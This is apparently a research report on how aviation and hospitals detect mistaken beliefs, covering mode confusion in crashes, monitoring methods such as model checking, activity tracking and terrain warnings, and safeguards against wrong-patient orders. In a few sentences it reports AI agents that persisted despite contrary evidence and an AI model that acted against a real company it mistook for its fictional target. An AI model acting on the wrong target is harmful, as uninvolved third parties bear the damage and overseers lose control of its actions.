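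### Looking at the mode label without noticing it

A pilot who misses a mode change may never have looked at the mode label, or may have looked without taking it in. Randall Mumaw of Boeing, Nadine Sarter and Christopher Wickens used eye tracking to tell these cases apart. Mumaw (2000) describes the set-up in *What's it doing now?*. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers changed the runway and the permitted altitudes during the flight, which forced the pilots to reset the automation. They also changed some mode labels artificially to see whether anyone noticed.

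The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels. They often did not check the label after selecting a mode themselves, and they often missed changes that the automation made on its own.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe 20 pilots whose autopilot was in a mode that would keep the aircraft at cruising altitude when it should have started down. Four made sure they had the right mode before the descent point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend.

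Those nine may not have registered what the label said, or may have read it correctly without knowing what it meant for the descent. Eye tracking can't distinguish these possibilities. Mumaw and Billman also point out that pilots' minds wander while their eyes stay on an instrument, and that pilots sometimes notice a change in their peripheral vision.

A simulator can't reproduce everything about an ordinary flight, and the pilots knew researchers were watching them. If being watched affected them at all, it probably made them more careful, so the results may understate how often pilots miss such things at work.

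### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud with 96 people on board. The crew had planned to approach runway 23. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, air traffic control told them this would mean a delay, and they accepted runway 05 instead when already very close to the start of the new approach.

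*The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a summary by the German university research group RVS, reports that the aircraft began to descend from 5,000 feet, 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon the crew was using. It should have been losing about 800 feet per minute but was losing 3,300. Two miles further on, where it should have been at 4,300 feet, it hit a mountain at 2,620 feet. At 3,300 feet per minute, that 2,380-foot descent would have taken about 43 seconds. The crash killed 87 people.

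The leading explanation is a mode error. The A320's pilots used the same knob to set either a vertical speed or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. The approach called for an angle of about 3.3 degrees, which at the aircraft's speed is roughly 800 feet per minute. The window would have shown "-3.3" in angle mode, but in vertical speed mode it showed "-33", meaning 3,300 feet per minute. A pilot who dialled in the right digits in the wrong mode would have commanded a descent at four times the intended rate. The pilot might have forgotten to change the mode, or might have intended to use vertical speed and entered the angle from habit.

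Later accounts often treat the crew's mistaken belief about the mode as the established cause. Rosenkrans, for example, repeats a quotation that does so. However, the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) did not definitively explain the steep descent. Aviation Safety Network, a database of accidents, quotes the report's seventh conclusion, which did not rule out a failure of the control unit and stated only that the design of the mode controls "could have contributed".

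Within a month of the crash, the French aviation authority had warned airlines about confusing the two modes, but this doesn't show that investigators had proved the crew confused them. The Commission of Investigation said it had deliberately not limited its recommendations to direct or demonstrable causes, preferring to err on the side of safety. That was sensible, since pilots could confuse the modes whether or not this crew had.

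In Johnson and Pritchett's *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (1995), conducted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 12 airline pilots flew approaches in a simulator using the angle mode. During one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode, which caused a steep descent. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect it before the aircraft had gone well below its path. This makes it much more plausible that competent pilots could have failed to notice a descent like the one at Strasbourg. It doesn't show that the Strasbourg pilots entered the wrong value, because the experimenter changed the mode in the simulator.

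### Helios 522, 2005

Unlike the crew at Strasbourg, the crew of Helios Airways Flight 522 had a loud alarm that correctly warned them something was wrong.

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737-300 took off from Larnaca in Cyprus for Athens with 121 people on board. Before the flight, engineers had tested the cabin for leaks and left the pressurisation switch on manual. The Greek investigators concluded in their 2006 report that the pilots missed this in their checks. As the aircraft climbed, the air in the cabin grew thinner.

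At about 12,000 feet, a horn sounded to warn of low cabin pressure. On this aircraft, the same horn sounds on the ground if the crew tries to take off with the flaps or other controls in the wrong position, and pilots rarely hear it in flight. The captain told the airline's operations centre that he had a take-off configuration warning, although the aircraft had been in the air for several minutes and this warning could no longer apply.

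The crew then received more evidence, which they also interpreted separately. A light indicated a problem cooling the electronic equipment, which thin air can cause. The captain discussed the cooling system with an engineer on the ground. The engineer said he had asked whether the pressurisation switch was on automatic, and the captain had replied by asking where to find the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment.

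The pilots lost consciousness soon afterwards. The autopilot took the aircraft up to 34,000 feet and on to Athens, where it circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone on board.

Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, so the later conversation isn't reliable evidence of how a healthy crew reasons. The first misreading is better evidence, because the horn sounds when the cabin air is still about as thin as on a 10,000-foot mountain, where most people can think reasonably well for a few minutes. But the cockpit recorder kept only the last half hour of sound, and the pilots had lost consciousness long before then. Investigators had to infer the pilots' thinking from their actions and from what they said to people on the ground.

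The horn's ambiguity contributed to the pilots' mistake, since a warning that named the problem would have been harder to misread. But one of the horn's two meanings was impossible in flight. The pilots apparently chose the meaning they knew best and then looked for a technical fault that would fit it. Paying more attention to the alarm would have helped only if they had also questioned their explanation of it.

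Some crews do not respond to warnings. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which a disoriented pilot kept pushing the nose down while a voice called out "terrain, terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds.

### Keeping to the plan

The Helios crew also kept climbing while they tried to work out what was wrong. Researchers use the term "plan continuation" for the tendency to stick to a plan after the evidence has turned against it. The evidence for a plan is usually clear and comes first, while the evidence against it builds up slowly and is easier to explain away. Changing the plan also takes work, often when the crew is busiest. A crew may therefore press on without ever deliberately deciding to.

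In 1999, Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared weather radar with the tracks of aircraft arriving at Dallas–Fort Worth and identified nearly 2,000 encounters with thunderstorm cells. In about two-thirds of them, the aircraft flew through the storm instead of going around it. Pilots were more likely to fly through a storm near the airport, after dark, behind another aircraft or when they were running more than 15 minutes late.

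Being late doesn't make a storm safer, so that result suggests that crews continued partly for reasons other than the weather. Following another aircraft can be a weather-related reason, because the one in front may have reported a smooth ride. Radar tracks don't show what a crew knew or intended, and continuing wasn't necessarily a mistake in any particular case. Nearly all such flights land safely, and that experience helps explain why pilots make a habit of continuing.

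Plan continuation doesn't require a false premise, since a pilot may understand the weather and take the risk anyway. But a false premise makes stopping harder because it gives the pilot a reason to dismiss contrary evidence. The AI agents in the 2026 incidents also persisted despite such evidence, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team wanted airlines to train pilots that if the aircraft isn't doing what they expect and they don't understand why, they should first put it back on its intended path, with simpler automation or by hand, and then work out the problem.

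### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain an accident?

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued for years that "loss of situation awareness" doesn't explain why crews like these crashed or went off course. After an accident, investigators know how it ended and therefore which information mattered. They list the information the crew didn't act on, call that gap a loss of situation awareness, and then name the loss as the cause, although the gap is their only evidence for it. In a 2004 paper, Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called such terms "folk models" and complained that nobody could prove them wrong.

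Woods and Sarter point out that the information a crew missed looks critical only in hindsight. Accident reviewers ask how the crew could have missed it because they know what happened next, but at the time it was one reading among dozens. Woods and Sarter add that blaming either the people or the automation overlooks how the two fail together.

If the leading explanation of the Strasbourg crash is right, the pilots were descending too fast without knowing it, and saying that they lost situation awareness only repeats this. It is more useful to say that one knob set two different quantities and that the window showed nearly the same digits for both, because a designer can change the knob or the display.

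Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness is a legitimate scientific concept because researchers can measure it without knowing how a flight ends. Mumaw and Billman describe one such measurement, in which an evaluator briefly hides the displays in a simulator and asks the pilot for the current value of a reading. A pilot can do badly on this test during an uneventful flight, or do well and still crash for some other reason. A claim that a pilot has poor situation awareness can therefore be shown to be false, which answers the charge that the concept is circular.

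The reply works for simulators but is much weaker for accident reports, because no one asked the Helios pilots during the flight what they thought the horn meant. The German study of hospital incidents has the same weakness, because its experts judged each case after reading how it had turned out.

Mumaw and Billman cite an analysis of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews had lost track of what their aircraft was doing. In every one, the crew's attention had moved away from controlling the flight path beforehand. That is more informative than the label "loss of awareness" alone, but crews presumably are also distracted on thousands of flights that end normally. Without a comparison with those flights, nobody can tell how much the distraction contributed.

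Dekker's criticism is therefore strongest when an investigation uses the term without explaining what went wrong in the crew's understanding. That explanation makes the term more useful because different failures need different remedies. In the 747 study, the pilots who never looked at the wrong mode label needed something to draw their attention to it, while the nine who did look needed an indication that the aircraft was not going to descend.

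## How can a cockpit detect that its crew has the wrong picture?

No instrument measures what a pilot believes, so engineers have to detect a mistaken belief indirectly. They can search a design for confusing behaviour before anyone flies it, or compare what the crew does with what the situation calls for. They can also warn of a danger regardless of what the crew thinks, or ask the pilots what they believe.

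### Searching the design in advance

A pilot has a mental model of how the autopilot will respond. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, treats a surprise as a point where the autopilot departs from that model. If an engineer writes down the rules for both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model, a program can run them side by side, try the possible events in every order, and check every resulting state for disagreements. This technique is called model checking.

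Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. Air traffic control had cleared one crew to climb to 5,000 feet. Setting that altitude "armed" the autopilot's altitude capture, so the autopilot would level off on arrival. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot automatically switched into capture mode to level off, which also disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of capture mode. With the capture disarmed, the autopilot would no longer stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as they passed the altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he stepped in.

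Rushby reduced this to three facts. Two describe the autopilot: its vertical mode, and whether capture is armed. The other is whether the pilot believes the aircraft will level off. He assumed that the pilot follows a simple rule, that capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot cancels it. In reality the aircraft levels off if capture is armed or if capture mode is already active, so the pilot is right as long as this holds:

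*pilot expects to level off = (capture is armed) or (mode is capture)*

The program found a sequence of three events that breaks the rule:

| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects to level off? | Will it level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms capture | vertical speed | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | capture | no | yes | yes |
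| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | **yes** | **no** |

The search took 0.24 seconds. The researchers Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found this trap by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby added this repair to his model, the program found a new disagreement. A pilot who selected altitude hold during the climb would now cancel the capture without realising it. He fixed that, and the next search found another disagreement. If a pilot presses the capture button again to cancel the capture after capture mode has begun, the pilot expects to keep climbing but the aircraft levels off. Rushby made the button do nothing in capture mode, and the program then checked all seven reachable states and found no disagreements.

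He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment. This produced many disagreements, but they stopped mattering once he added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The eye-tracking studies of 747 pilots give some reason to doubt that real pilots would check so reliably.

Model checking needs an accurate account of the machine's rules and a plausible guess at what the pilot thinks those rules are, which an engineer can take from the training manual. The guess doesn't have to match any particular pilot, because the aim is to find traps, not to prove that a design has none. But if the program finds no disagreement, that result applies only to the rules it was given, and Rushby said he had no idea whether the rules he used matched those of a real aircraft.

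Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, studied a more realistic system and started with 19 known ways for it to enter its basic roll mode, which pilots never select directly. Like Butler and colleagues, they used a failed proof to look for exceptions, and they found two more. None of the 21 was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the design well had not listed them all. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, applied the same kind of search outside aviation, to an automated driving system, and found 52 mode changes that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed.

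The search takes place before the flight, so it can't detect whether a particular crew is confused now. It also leaves out distraction and simple slips. Joshi and colleagues cite a 1999 Australian survey of 1,268 pilots in which 73% said they had accidentally selected a wrong mode, which can happen even when a pilot understands the design well.

### Comparing the crew's actions with the situation

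An instructor in the cockpit may notice that a pilot is confused when the pilot does something that makes no sense at that moment. The NASA researcher Todd Callantine and his colleagues built the Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS), software that works in a similar way.

CATS receives the aircraft's state, including its active modes, and the instructions from air traffic control. From these it derives a short description of the situation, such as "the selected altitude does not match the cleared altitude". Its model of the pilot's job attaches conditions to each action, and CATS predicts every action whose conditions the situation meets. It then compares the pilots' actions with its predictions.

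An unexpected action may still be correct, since pilots can often fly a manoeuvre in several acceptable ways. CATS therefore checks the action's effect before classifying it. If the action engages a mode that suits the situation, CATS accepts it as an alternative method. Otherwise, CATS flags it as an error. CATS can also flag when the crew omits an expected action or takes the right action with the wrong value.

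Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer (1999), in *GT-CATS*, tested an early version of the software on ten airline pilots, who each flew five scenarios in a desktop simulator of the Boeing 757 and 767. The software correctly predicted 51% of the pilots' 2,089 actions and explained another 28% afterwards. The researchers judged the other 21% to be pilot errors (2% of all actions), actions the software could have explained with small changes (13%), and actions that needed further research (6%).

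Most of the errors were ones a detector of mode confusion should find. Pilots tried to engage the vertical navigation mode after the aircraft had begun to capture its altitude, and some had not noticed the change. None of the errors endangered the simulated flight.

The figures are less encouraging for building an alarm. For every real error, there were nine or ten legitimate actions that the software failed to interpret correctly. It gave some of those a wrong explanation, which would not have triggered an alarm, but the rest could easily have caused more false alarms than real ones. The software had particular trouble when pilots switched between several modes before settling on one. It also predicted 317 actions that the pilots never took, usually because the situation had changed or they had chosen another method, while the researchers recorded only one genuine omission. The small changes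 would have helped, but the researchers worked them out from the same flights and did not test them on new ones.

*Activity Tracking for Pilot Error Detection from Flight Data* (Callantine, 2002) reports a test of a later version of CATS on data recorded in flight on NASA's Boeing 757 research aircraft. Air traffic control had cleared the crew to climb from 12,000 to 16,000 feet. CATS predicted that a pilot would set the new altitude, but a pilot first pressed the switch for vertical navigation mode, which can't engage until a new altitude is set. CATS waited, found that the aircraft was still holding 12,000 feet, and flagged the press as an error. It also flagged a second early press. The crew then began the climb in a different mode, which CATS accepted.

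Both errors were harmless, and the crew corrected them within moments. The example shows that the method can work on real flight data, but it doesn't provide a rate of misses or false alarms. Callantine acknowledged that it was unreasonable to hold a test flight to strict procedures. The recordings also did not include the air traffic instructions, so these had to be taken from someone's notes of what happened in the cockpit.

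There is some evidence that this kind of tracking can help a crew. Callantine and colleagues describe an earlier computerised checklist that checked pilots' actions against written procedures and dimmed each step as they completed it. It nearly eliminated procedural errors compared with a paper checklist, though only four crews took part.

Activity tracking depends on information about the state of the system, the operator's goals and the accepted procedures. Unlike most workplaces, an airliner supplies most of this information in a form that software can use. Even so, the software can't detect a false belief until it changes what the pilot does. A pilot who wrongly expects the autopilot to level off may do nothing during the climb, just as a pilot who was right to expect it would.

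### Warning of the consequence

Ground warnings don't depend on what the crew believes. An aircraft flying towards a mountain is in danger whether its pilots chose the wrong mode, misread a chart or fell asleep, and the same warning applies in every case.

US airlines have had to carry ground proximity warning systems since 1974. The first ones relied on a radio altimeter, which measures the distance straight down, so they gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. The American Airlines crew that hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995 had such a system. They had sent the aircraft towards the wrong radio beacon. The warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact, and they could not climb fast enough. The crash killed 159 people. The Air Inter A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had no ground proximity warning system.

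The newer terrain awareness and warning system, or TAWS, checks the terrain ahead by combining the aircraft's GPS position and flight path with a stored map of the world's terrain and obstacles, according to NBAA, the US trade association for business aviation. If the projected path meets the ground, the system warns the crew to pull up.

TAWS is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. Such accidents were once the leading cause of death in commercial aviation. Potter (2006), in *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, a report from the US regulator, found that no US-registered aeroplane with TAWS had had one. But the last deadline for fitting TAWS had passed only 14 months earlier, and accidents of this kind were already rare. Two earlier government studies concluded that TAWS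 could have prevented 95 to 100% of the past accidents they examined. Studies like these have to assume that the crew would have responded properly.

According to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, third-generation jets, which introduced electronic map displays and flight management computers, have an 87% lower rate of fatal terrain crashes than second-generation jets. Newer jets, starting with the A320, had no such crashes in the ten years to 2025. Airbus credits the 87% reduction to TAWS together with better displays and navigation, but the figures don't separate their effects. Airlines were also training their pilots differently. In 1992, the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, had set up an international task force to halve these accidents in five years.

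Comparing countries would give better evidence than a trend over time, and an early British review contains a rough comparison. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, saw signs that terrain accidents had fallen in the United States but not worldwide. The United States required the first ground warnings, and the CAA suggested that accidents might not have fallen worldwide because some countries did not require them. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that terrain warnings have saved many lives, but nobody can say precisely how many crashes they have prevented.

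These crashes still happen. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded one in 2025 in which a turboprop airliner hit terrain and 48 people died. Airbus's count leaves it out because it covers only Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers. Among turbine aircraft, NBAA (2026) counts 38 accidents and 114 deaths from 2017 to 2025. AVweb's *NBAA Pushes New Effort To Curb CFIT Accidents* quotes the leader of NBAA's project on these accidents, who considers the main limitation to be "crew response to warnings". A pilot may also switch the system off because of nuisance warnings, as Lacagnina (2024) reports of a crash in Nepal that killed 22 people.

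The take-off configuration warning, the horn that the Helios crew thought they were hearing, applies the same idea on the runway. It checks the flaps and other controls when the pilots push the throttles forward. A crew that has forgotten to set the flaps usually believes they are set, and the horn alerts them to the mistake while there is still room to stop.

There are no figures for this horn comparable to those for TAWS, partly because a successful warning leads to an abandoned take-off rather than an accident report. Accidents show how it fails. In Detroit in 1987 and Madrid in 2008, crews of MD-82 airliners tried to take off without setting the flaps, and the warning did not sound. The two crashes killed 310 people. In Buenos Aires in 1999, the horn on a Boeing 737 sounded, but the crew continued the take-off, and 65 people died.

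These warnings cover only dangers that a designer anticipated and an instrument can measure. They can also come late, because they sound only after the mistake has brought the aircraft close to harm. In the NASA simulator, a recorded voice repeated "altitude" as the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet. The warning was correct, but the aircraft had already left its assigned altitude, and the captain could not tell from the word which of his beliefs about the autopilot was wrong.

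### Asking the pilot

The most direct way to discover a false belief is to ask about it. Mica Endsley, who divided situation awareness into three levels, developed the standard method in the late 1980s. It is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, and it works in a simulator:

1. Before the session, researchers list what a competent operator should know at each of the three levels.
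2. At a moment the pilot can't predict, they freeze the simulation and blank the displays.
3. They ask a random selection of questions from the list. A pilot might have to give the altitude, name the active mode and say where the aircraft will level off.
4. They compare the answers with the simulator's own record of that moment, and then resume the flight.

SAGAT can catch a false belief before the pilot acts on it, which neither activity tracking nor a terrain warning can do. Stopping a flight to ask questions might affect the rest of the flight, so Endsley tested this with fighter pilots in simulated air combat and published the results in 1995. Up to three freezes in a session, each up to two minutes long, had no detectable effect on how well the pilots fought. In a second experiment, pilots could still answer accurately five or six minutes after a freeze, so their memories did not seem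 to fade while they answered the questions.

These experiments were small and could easily have missed a modest effect. Combat results are also a coarse measure, since a pilot might fight equally well while paying more attention to whatever the researchers asked about last time. Endsley's remedy is to draw the questions at random from a long list, so that preparing for them would mean paying attention to everything that matters. But pilots who expect a test might still watch their instruments more carefully than usual, in which case SAGAT would overstate their awareness.

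Another objection is that blanking the displays turns the exercise into a memory test. A pilot who can't remember the exact airspeed may still know where to find it in half a second, which is usually enough in a real cockpit. The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues designed an alternative that leaves the displays on and times the answers. A slow answer suggests that the pilot had to search for the information. But the pilot now has to answer while working, which adds to the workload, and the question may prompt a look at the instrument the pilot had been neglecting.

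In 2021 Endsley reviewed 243 studies that had used one method or the other. She concluded that the two predicted performance about equally well, that SAGAT was better at detecting differences in awareness, and that the evidence did not support the worries about disruption and memory. The number of studies makes her conclusions fairly persuasive, although she invented SAGAT herself. The evidence best supports using the methods to compare groups, for example to see whether pilots understand one display better than another. A handful of questions gives much less information about whether one pilot is confused at a particular moment.

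Nobody can freeze a real flight to question the pilots, but many airlines require pilots to call out mode changes so that the other pilot can check them. Making a call-out can draw a pilot's attention to the mode label, which would disturb a measurement of awareness but is useful here. However, the procedure relies on the pilots noticing the change in the first place.

### Which methods need a record of the true situation

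Three of these methods compare something with the truth during the flight, so they need a source of truth that does not depend on the crew. Activity tracking uses the aircraft's data and the air traffic instructions, and SAGAT uses the simulator's record. Without that record, researchers could only compare the two pilots' answers with each other. A disagreement would show that at least one pilot was wrong, but a shared mistake would go undetected. Warnings need much less information. TAWS requires only a position, a flight path and a map of the terrain, which helps explain why it is in service on thousands of aircraft while CATS remained a research tool.

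Model checking examines a design rather than a crew, so it can be done without flight records, but it requires a correct description of the machine.

The record also has to be right, and the pilots may be unable to tell when it's wrong. In Detroit, investigators found that the take-off warning had no electrical power, but never established why. For terrain warnings, IATA tells airlines to keep the terrain database up to date and to take the aircraft's position from GPS. It also wants crews to report GPS interference to air traffic control, because a system with the wrong position will compare the flight path with the wrong terrain.

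## How do hospitals catch orders meant for another patient?

A doctor can choose the right drug and dose for a patient but enter the order in someone else's record, because the doctor is wrong about whose record is open. Of the errors that hospitals study, this is the closest to an AI agent running a sensible command on the wrong system.

*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a man whose heart had stopped. His medical team did not try to revive him because they had opened another patient's record by mistake and followed the do-not-resuscitate order in it.

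Lambert (2022) points out in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* that paper charts differed in thickness and handwriting. These differences gave doctors more clues about whose chart they had open. On a screen, one patient's record looks much like another's.

### Finding the errors in the order log

Hospitals once relied on staff to report wrong-patient orders, and the average American hospital recorded about nine a year. Jason Adelman, a doctor and patient-safety researcher, and his colleagues found a way to detect far more of them in the logs of the ordering software. Their "retract-and-reorder" measure flags this sequence:

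1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within ten minutes.
3. Within another ten minutes, that clinician places the same order for a different patient.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) tested the measure in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* by telephoning clinicians soon after the software flagged them. Of 223 flagged events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. The researchers then ran the measure on a year of records from four hospitals and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders and adds that one clinician in six had made the mistake.

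Some of the false alarms were coincidences. For example, a doctor might cancel a duplicate order and then order the same test for the next patient.

The ten-minute limit helps separate real errors from changes of plan. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* (Adelman, 2022) reports a second validation in another hospital system with different software. With the original limit, 188 of 245 flagged events were real errors, almost the same share as before. Allowing 30 minutes for the cancellation added 84 events, but only 24 of them were errors. A doctor who cancels an order after 20 minutes has often changed the plan, perhaps because a test result has come in.

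The interviews also showed that interruptions explained 81% of the errors, according to Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. Typically, a doctor switched to another record to deal with the interruption and then carried on ordering without switching back. Researchers had suspected that clinicians were clicking on the name next to the one they wanted, but that explained only 11% of the errors.

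The measure's main weakness is that it finds an error only after the clinician has noticed and corrected it. If nobody notices, the order stands and the log looks normal. The measure also misses an error that the clinician notices after an hour, or one that a colleague cancels. The 76% is the share of flagged events that are real errors, and doesn't measure how many real errors go unflagged. Adelman found that clinicians had caught 93% of the confirmed wrong-patient errors themselves, but we can't treat this as a general rate, because the measure selects orders that the same person withdrew.

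This affects how to read the trials, nearly all of which use the measure to count errors. A lower count probably means that clinicians made fewer mistakes, but it could also mean that they noticed fewer. Spector and colleagues argue for using near misses because they have the same causes as errors that do harm and are up to 100 times more common, which gives researchers enough cases to run a trial. That is a good reason to use them, but a safeguard could still work best on mistakes that people would have caught anyway.

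### A click, a retyped identity and a pause

Adelman and colleagues used the measure to compare two safeguards in a randomised trial of 4,028 clinicians, covering 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age whenever they opened the ordering screen, and had to click once to confirm them. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen would open. A third group worked as usual.

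Compared with the third group, the click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2 to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29 to 50%). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two safeguards is unlikely to be due to chance.

A person can click "confirm" without reading anything, particularly after doing it hundreds of times. Retyping the patient's details is harder to do without thinking. If the wrong record is open, a doctor who types the intended patient's details from memory will find that they don't match, and one who copies them from the screen at least has to look at them. But retyping also took 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down.

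Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) tested a delay in *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system*. In five New York emergency departments, a box appeared at the start of every ordering session, and doctors had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. NEJM Journal Watch reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The pause added about two minutes to a doctor's shift, which came to an hour and a half of doctors' time for each error prevented.

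This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so something else that changed in those months could have contributed to the fall in errors. Doctors also backed out of roughly one session in 200 because they had the wrong patient. That rate is much higher than the measured fall in errors, even allowing for several orders per session, so presumably many of those doctors would have noticed the mistake without the box.

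These safeguards suit slips and lapses, in which the clinician means to do the right thing but does something else. Adelman classified 97% of confirmed wrong-patient errors this way. Because the doctor had the right patient in mind, a prompt to check the name was often enough. Such a prompt would help much less if the person had the wrong target in mind. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were nearly identical, and it could have retyped the company's name without noticing the mistake.

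### One record at a time

Based on expert opinion, American safety guidance recommended in 2016 that doctors be stopped from having several records open at once. This seems sensible if interruptions cause most of these errors.

Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues tested the recommendation on 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019). They randomly assigned half the clinicians to a limit of one open record and the other half to a limit of four. Over 18 months and 12 million orders, errors occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions in the one-record group and 88.0 in the four-record group, a difference well within chance.

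The trial was a weaker test than its size suggests, because clinicians who could open four records at once had only one open in 66% of their sessions. The emergency departments were a better test, because that figure was only 35% there, and the two groups' error rates were still almost identical.

A possible explanation is that the restriction doesn't address what happens during an interruption. A doctor who has to close one record to open another can still forget to go back. The restriction also created new risks, since some clinicians got round it by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud. The latest revision of the guidance drops the recommendation, as Weatherford and colleagues explain.

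### Photographs and distinctive names

Most research since 2020 has been on patient photographs. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2.6 million emergency-department orders and found that the odds of a wrong-patient order were 28% lower when the record displayed the patient's photograph, or 43% lower after adjusting for other differences between patients. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so the patients whom staff had time to photograph may have differed from the rest in ways the adjustments missed.

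A randomised trial has since supported the finding. Columbia University's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors* lists 10,426 participants and four conditions: no photograph, one in the banner at the top of the record, one in a pop-up that the clinician had to click, or both. AHRQ, the US agency that funded the work, reports in *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* that all three uses of photographs significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner did about as well as the pop-up, and using both gave no statistically significant further reduction. AHRQ does not give the size of the reductions.

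So a safeguard can work without interrupting anyone. In the 2013 trial, the doctor had to click to confirm the patient's name, sex and age, which are easy to skim. A photograph of an elderly man is hard to overlook when the doctor is thinking about a young woman. It also takes none of the doctor's time, and Adelman prefers the banner because it doesn't add to the many alerts that clinicians already ignore. But the hospital has to take the photographs, and only about 40% of patients had one when the trial began.

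Photographs are little help with newborns because they look alike, and many newborns also have placeholder names such as "Babygirl Jackson". Adelman's group tried names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", in a 50-bed intensive care unit, and the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. But Columbia University's *Grants* reports that only single babies benefited. Twins' names still differed by only one character, as in "1Wendysgirl" and "2Wendysgirl". The group has therefore designed a trial in which each baby in the unit gets a different picture, such as a lion or a rocket.

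Under the 2016 guidance, hospitals were to apply the same principle to the record system as a whole by making the training and test copies look clearly different from the live one. Developers could likewise use distinctive names and command prompts in an AI agent's test environment, although the agent can't rely on such labels if an exercise might contain fake ones.

### Comparing the drug with the diagnosis

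All these safeguards depend on the clinician to spot the mismatch. Software can also look for one by comparing the order with other information in the record. If a doctor orders a diabetes drug for someone with no diagnosis of diabetes, the diagnosis may be missing from the record, or the order may be meant for another patient.

Galanter, Falck and colleagues (2013), in *Indication-based prescribing prevents wrong-patient medication errors*, examined alerts of this kind at an academic medical centre. When a drug matched none of the patient's listed diagnoses, the software prompted the doctor to supply one. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, more than 100,000 alerts over six years intercepted 32 wrong-patient errors. An AHRQ summary of the study reports one intercepted error for every 4,000 alerts.

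That is a very low yield. Adelman's measure detected about one wrong-patient order in every 1,700 orders of any kind, and one might expect the error to be more common among orders that don't fit the patient's diagnoses. The studies took place in different hospitals and counted errors at different stages, but the comparison suggests that doctors may have clicked past many alerts about real errors.

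Most of the other alerts were correct only in that the drug matched no listed diagnosis. Diagnosis lists are often incomplete, so a mismatch is poor evidence that the order was meant for another patient. The check also can't detect an error when both patients have the same condition.

The alerts did have other uses. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) reports 176 cases in 127,458 alerts, or about one in 724, in which a doctor had confused two drugs with similar names. Many alerts also led the doctor to add a missing diagnosis, which was their original purpose.

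In Lambert's larger study, hospitals in New York and Chicago introduced similar alerts for 225 drugs. The study counted an order as intercepted when a doctor began it, abandoned it and then placed it for another patient within ten minutes. Interceptions rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders that qualified for an alert. In a statistical model that allowed for trends over time, the immediate rise attributed to the alerts was 78 per 100,000. These figures imply one extra interception for roughly every 800 to 1,300 alerts.

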